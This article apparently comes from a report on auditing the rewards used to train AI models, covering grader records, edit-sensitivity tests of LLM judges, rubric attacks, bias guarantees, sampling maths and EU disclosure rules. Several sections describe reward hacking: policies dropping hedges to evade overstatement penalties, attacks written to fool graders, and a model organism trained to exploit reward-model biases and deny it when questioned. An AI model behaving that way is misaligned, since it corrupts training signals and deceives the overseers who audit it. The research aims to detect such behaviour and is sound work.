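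Any missing record for a rule-based reward can mislead an auditor. The criteria are of little use without the grader's name and version, because two capable graders can apply them differently. Without the helpful-only score, an auditor of OpenAI's rules would miscalculate how much higher one refusal scored than another. The auditor also needs the exact text because of accidents like Google's misplaced penalty for shortcuts. If the grader had to choose its evidence before scoring, the record should also show that order.

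An auditor also needs records of failed gradings. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists. For 30 answers, the grader didn't return ten usable verdicts, and all 30 came from three of the 15 questions. In a training run, the developer's code would have to give such responses some reward, and an auditor should know what it was.

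Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. A verdict with a 200-word explanation takes up a little over a kilobyte, so ten million of them would fit in about 12 gigabytes.

But records don't let an auditor test how the grader behaves on new responses. Someone has to run the grader again to do that, which may be impossible if the developer rented it from another company that has since retired it. Fully explaining the grader's verdicts would also require its weights, base model and training data, as with a learned score. The rule-based audit is still easier, because a person can often work out the right verdict on a single criterion.

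Stored scores from a learned reward model are much less useful by themselves, because a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses. The auditor needs either the model itself or enough queries to run their tests. Some tests, such as token rankings or OpenAI's ARGO, can need a great many queries. An auditor with the weights could also look for a suspected bias using tools that examine the model's internals.

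An auditor can find some faults in the labelers' choices by examining the preference data, but also needs the base model, because the reward model can inherit preferences from it. If the developer retrained the reward model partway through training, the auditor needs every version and the dates each was used.

### Edits that should and shouldn't change a verdict

Most published tests that edit the input and rerun the grader use edits that shouldn't matter, such as swapping labels or adding padding. A grader that marks every criterion as met would pass all of them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both invariance, the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that change it. The grader that marks everything as met scores 100% on invariance and 0% on sensitivity, and one that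 changes its verdict after any edit scores the reverse. Both useless graders average 50%, so an auditor has to report the two rates separately.

The test concerned whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults over 65". Changing "adults over 65" to "adults" makes the claim broader, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" makes it more certain. Either edit overstates the evidence and should change the verdict.

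Someone has to decide which edits should matter, and using a language model to decide would test one model against another. Three people therefore compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which one had been edited. They disagreed so often about two kinds of padding that the researchers dropped both. Some of the padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim even though they look like filler.

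Seven graders then scored the sentences. The researchers made the graders comparable by setting a cut-off for each one so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
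| Deleting a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Changing the register | No | 5.3% |
| Changing the format | No | 2.9% |

The seven graders averaged 94.5% invariance but only 31.9% sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 9.3%. All seven detected wider claims more often than stronger ones. If a developer used such a grader to penalise overstatement, the policy could drop its hedges and usually avoid the penalty.

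The graders were mostly small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better. All five graders in Han and Kim's preliminary check could tell a clearly good response from a clearly bad one, but that is much easier than spotting a missing "may". A grader might also notice an edit but give the same score because the scale has no level in between.

An auditor could use the same pairs of sentences to test a learned reward model. But almost any edit changes a continuous score slightly, so the auditor should check whether meaningful edits move the score in the right direction, and by more than harmless edits do.

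An auditor can check a learned reward model more quickly by measuring how often it agrees with a public set of preferences, but high agreement can be misleading. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that read only surface features such as length and punctuation. The predictors picked the preferred response in 62.4% of RewardBench pairs and matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. An auditor should compare a reward model's accuracy with these figures rather than with 50%. Surface features were least predictive on RM-Bench, at 54.7%, because its designers varied the style of every pair.

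### Known answers and deliberate attacks

To measure a grader's reliability, an auditor needs at least some responses with known verdicts. KR-20, a statistic that can be computed without them, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the same responses, but it describes the set of answers more than the grader. Zhu built the science answers from known parts and therefore knew the correct verdict for every item. KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although Haiku was wrong 4.7% of the time. In simulations with that error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

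Testing a grader against known answers also shows which kind of error it makes more often. Haiku gave credit for 10.4% of the items missing from an answer, but rejected only 0.1% of those present. These rates imply that roughly 8% of its "met" verdicts were wrong and almost none of its "not met" verdicts were. An auditor of this grader should therefore spend nearly all their time on the "met" verdicts.

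Ordinary responses may not contain the mistakes a policy would learn to exploit, so it also makes sense to attack the grader. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) has one language model write responses meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. For example, an answer that is supposed to be "helpful, factual, and clear" might fluently describe a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days. The grader scores each attack, and another model decides whether the high-scoring responses violate the criterion, without seeing the score or the attacker's strategy.

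With one set of criteria, 46.4% of attacks succeeded. Rewriting the criteria, for instance by adding a clause about what not to reward or a maximum score for certain faults, reduced this to 36.0%. Agreement between graders barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An auditor who measured only agreement would have missed both how easy the original criteria were to exploit and the improvement. The success rates depend on how good the attacker is and on whether the checking model is right, so a low rate is weaker evidence than a high one.

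An auditor can attack a learned reward model in the same way, but with no written criteria to target, the auditor has to search for weaknesses by trial and error.

### What a guarantee against bias covers

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer something stronger than a test. They adjust a grader's scores so that irrelevant edits provably have a limited effect on average. The guarantee is

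$$\Pr\bigl[\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert > \tau\bigr]\le\delta$$

where *D* is a batch of responses, *D′* is the same batch after a random irrelevant edit to one response, and *M* gives the list of adjusted scores. The double bars measure the distance between the two lists. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, at most 1% of random edits move the scores by more than 0.5.

The method first measures how far such edits typically move the grader's original scores. Call this distance Δ (technically, a root-mean-square average). The guarantee requires

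$$\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}<\tau$$

With the values above, Δ must be below 0.5/14.1, or about 0.035. If Δ is actually 0.2, the method can still meet the requirement by shrinking all the scores towards a central value until they move less than 0.035. This reduces a 5-point gap between two responses to less than 0.9 points. Finally, the method adds random noise to the scores.

Feuer and colleagues' formula sets only an upper limit on the noise, and the guarantee also holds with less noise, even though they present the noise as the remedy for bias. In the example, the guarantee holds because the scores are shrunk. Shrinking doesn't change which response scores higher, so if a bias put the worse response first, it stays first unless the noise happens to reverse the order. A grader that gave every response the same score would satisfy the guarantee and score 100% on invariance.

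The guarantee covers one fixed batch, the kinds of edit the researchers chose, and any unknown bias with no larger an effect than those edits have. It doesn't cover accuracy, and it holds only if they estimated Δ correctly from a limited number of edits. In tests with four older graders, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. τ is 0.5 in the paper's abstract but 0.05 in its description of the experiments, which would be ten times as strict.

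This is more useful for a benchmark, where the batch stays the same, than for training, where the policy keeps generating new responses. A training algorithm that rescales the rewards for each prompt would also undo the shrinking. An auditor given such a guarantee should ask which edits and which batch it covers, and still check whether the verdicts are right.

### Checking ten million verdicts

Suppose a training run scores a million responses on ten criteria each, producing ten million verdicts. An auditor who spent a minute on each verdict would need more than 80 years of full-time work, so they have to check a sample.

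If a share *p* of all verdicts is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 verdicts, this is 5% when *p* is about 1%. An auditor who checks 300 verdicts and finds no errors can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%.

| Verdicts checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Verdicts that could still be wrong |
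|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

These limits assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who misses half of them can conclude only that the error rate is below about 2% after 300 checks. The limits also assume that the auditor samples verdicts one at a time. Checking all ten verdicts from each of 30 responses is less informative, because errors tend to occur together. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. More than a third of the verdicts on those five items were wrong, compared with about 3.5% on the rest.

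Rare errors matter because a policy that finds one can repeat it. Suppose all the responses share the same ten criteria, and the policy learns to fool the grader on one of them in the last tenth of training. If 5% of the verdicts on that criterion are then wrong, the exploit accounts for 5,000 of the ten million verdicts, or 0.05%. A random sample of 300 from all the verdicts has a 14% chance of including at least one of these errors, while a random sample of 60 from that criterion and period has a 95% chance.

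The auditor can use the records to decide where to look. They can sample each criterion and stage of training separately, and look more closely at criteria whose pass rate rose quickly. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best detector of planted biases also compared early responses with late ones.

A learned reward model produces scores rather than verdicts that an auditor could mark right or wrong. The auditor can instead sample pairs of responses and ask people whether the higher-scoring one is better. The same arithmetic applies, but people often disagree, so errors are harder to define.

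### Auditing the trained model instead

An auditor who can't access the reward may have to examine the policy it produced. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 auditing game in which Anthropic tested this approach. Anthropic had trained a policy to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so, and four teams with different access audited that policy rather than a reward model. A successful team would have learned the policy's objective, but not how any reward had scored its responses.

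Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar policy from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited more of these biases and, finally, to deny doing so when questioned. After that, automated questioning almost never got the policy to reveal its aim, even when the questioner already knew what it was.

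Asking a model to continue a text about "the assistant" revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of attempts with Anthropic's original model, but rarely worked on the new one. Examining the model's internals was more promising. One sparse autoencoder feature became active when the policy exploited any of several quite different biases, although the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the answer.

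The training records would have made this much easier. In the replication, a language model used a list of biases to count how many relevant ones each response exploited, and that count was the reward. Anyone with the list could have seen what the reward encouraged, but not how far the policy would generalise. The researchers left five biases out of the preference training, and the policy learned to exploit those too, after training on documents that described them. An auditor would therefore need to check the policy as well as the reward.

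Such games are hard to repeat because people can't play the same one again once they know the answer, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out. In a later blind game, Anthropic again had auditors examine trained models, this time three trained to sabotage its work. To compare the two kinds of reward, one could plant the same fault in a rubric and in a learned reward model, then give different teams the records and access in the table above.

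### What developers disclose

Developers publish some information about their rewards, but not in a standard form. OpenAI has described the propositions behind its Rule-Based Rewards and the rubrics it extracted from two reward models. Google has reported its accident with the penalty for shortcuts. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 have said what kind of reward model they use. From these accounts, an outsider can learn how a reward works in general or how one went wrong, but usually can't recompute the reward for a particular response.

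The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their training. Under *Annex XI*, developers must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what they designed the model to optimise for, and how they obtained and selected the data. For models that pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks to the public from the most capable models, they must also describe, where applicable, how they adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning. These requirements don't mention reward models, graders or criteria, though one could reasonably read them as covering rewards.

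The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* recommends about 400 words on the whole training process and 200 on the reasons for design choices. Four hundred words would allow roughly one word for each of the 329 criteria that Gaebler and colleagues derived from Anthropic's constitution. The form's example covers the last stage of training in one sentence, stating that the developer trained the model on human preferences for ten epochs, or passes through the data. An answer like that might be accepted, but it wouldn't reveal whether the developer used a reward model.

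The form is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the law. The sections on training go only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request, so the form gives independent auditors no right to see them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials could use such a request to ask for more than the form contains, if they need it for their work. It is less clear whether the power to evaluate a general-purpose model extends to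 a separate reward model used only in training.

Developers who sign the code also promise to describe how they intend their models with systemic risk to behave. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, this description includes the principles a model should follow, how it should prioritise them, what it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents of this kind. An auditor could compare such a description with the criteria and weights, but would still need the criteria and weights themselves, as Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy shows.
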